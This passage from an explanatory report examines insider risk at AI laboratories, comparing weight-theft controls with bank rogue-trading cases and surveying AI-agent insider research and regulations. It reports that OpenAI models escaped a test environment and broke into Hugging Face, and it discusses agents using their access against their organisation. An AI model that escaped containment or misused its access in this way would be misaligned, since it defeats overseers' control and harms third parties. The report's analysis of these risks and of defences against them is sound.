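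Laboratories have some outside records, such as electricity bills and cloud invoices, but these mostly show computing use. To track access to model weights, a laboratory depends on its own access and network logs, so an administrator who can alter those logs is as dangerous as a trader who runs the back office.

The harm may also be impossible to limit afterwards. Société Générale's losses on Kerviel's position stopped once the bank had closed it. A laboratory cannot be sure of recovering every copy of stolen weights, and no amount of capital would compensate for a coup or a deadly biological attack. Bank controls often discover unauthorised trading after it has started, which may be soon enough to save the bank. For laboratories, controls that prevent people from stealing weights or giving models secret loyalties, such as requiring two people to approve access, deserve more of the effort.

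### AI agents as insiders

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, can also have access to code, data and computing power. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, point out that most insider-risk rules cover only people, although an agent may also use its access against its organisation's wishes. They recommend testing agents for such behaviour, monitoring them continuously and limiting the harm they can do if both checks fail. Much of their evidence comes from artificial tests, but Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella,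 wants every agent to have its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Neely adds that even a brilliant analyst does not get signing rights over a company's treasury account. The risks from models and people are less alike than Pistillo and colleagues suggest in calling them "functionally indistinguishable". A laboratory can test an agent thousands of times before giving it access, but cannot deter it with the threat of prison. Copies of the same model may also share a fault, so approval by another copy is a weaker check than approval by an independent person.

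### What laboratories and governments had adopted by late 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers have promised to protect model weights against insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it required two people to authorise access to weights and had begun limiting how fast data could leave its systems. But Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, says that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope" for that level of protection.

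Most of the public evidence for these controls comes from the companies, and some of their promises are too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero for measurable security thresholds. The developer had promised to make its weights "extremely difficult" to steal, but only once it saw evidence that its models had dangerous abilities. Even specific promises need testing, because controls can exist without working. UBS's 2010 review counted new controls as improvements although some of them did not work.

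California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers must report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific, because companies that sign it agree to protect against insider threats.

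Delaney and colleagues recommend sending details of insider controls to regulators in confidence, so that dishonest employees cannot use them to evade the controls. This is sensible, but the public then has to rely on regulators to judge whether the controls work. Legislation on outside audits, such as SB 315 in Illinois, would help most if it required auditors to obtain logs and cloud bills directly rather than through the research team.

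In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. How useful these arrangements are will depend on what the evaluators can see without asking permission. American examiners visited Daiwa's New York branch every year but did not ask Bankers Trust to confirm what the branch held.

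SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, and it protects whistleblowers from retaliation if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. At Allfirst and UBS, however, back-office and accounting staff asked the questions that exposed the fraud. A laboratory employee in a similar role, such as one who checks computing bills, might have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

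Protecting an employee who raises a concern does not make anyone act on it. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that, months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed senior executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The employees said executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and now regularly reviews its internal tools. One of Reuters' sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026.
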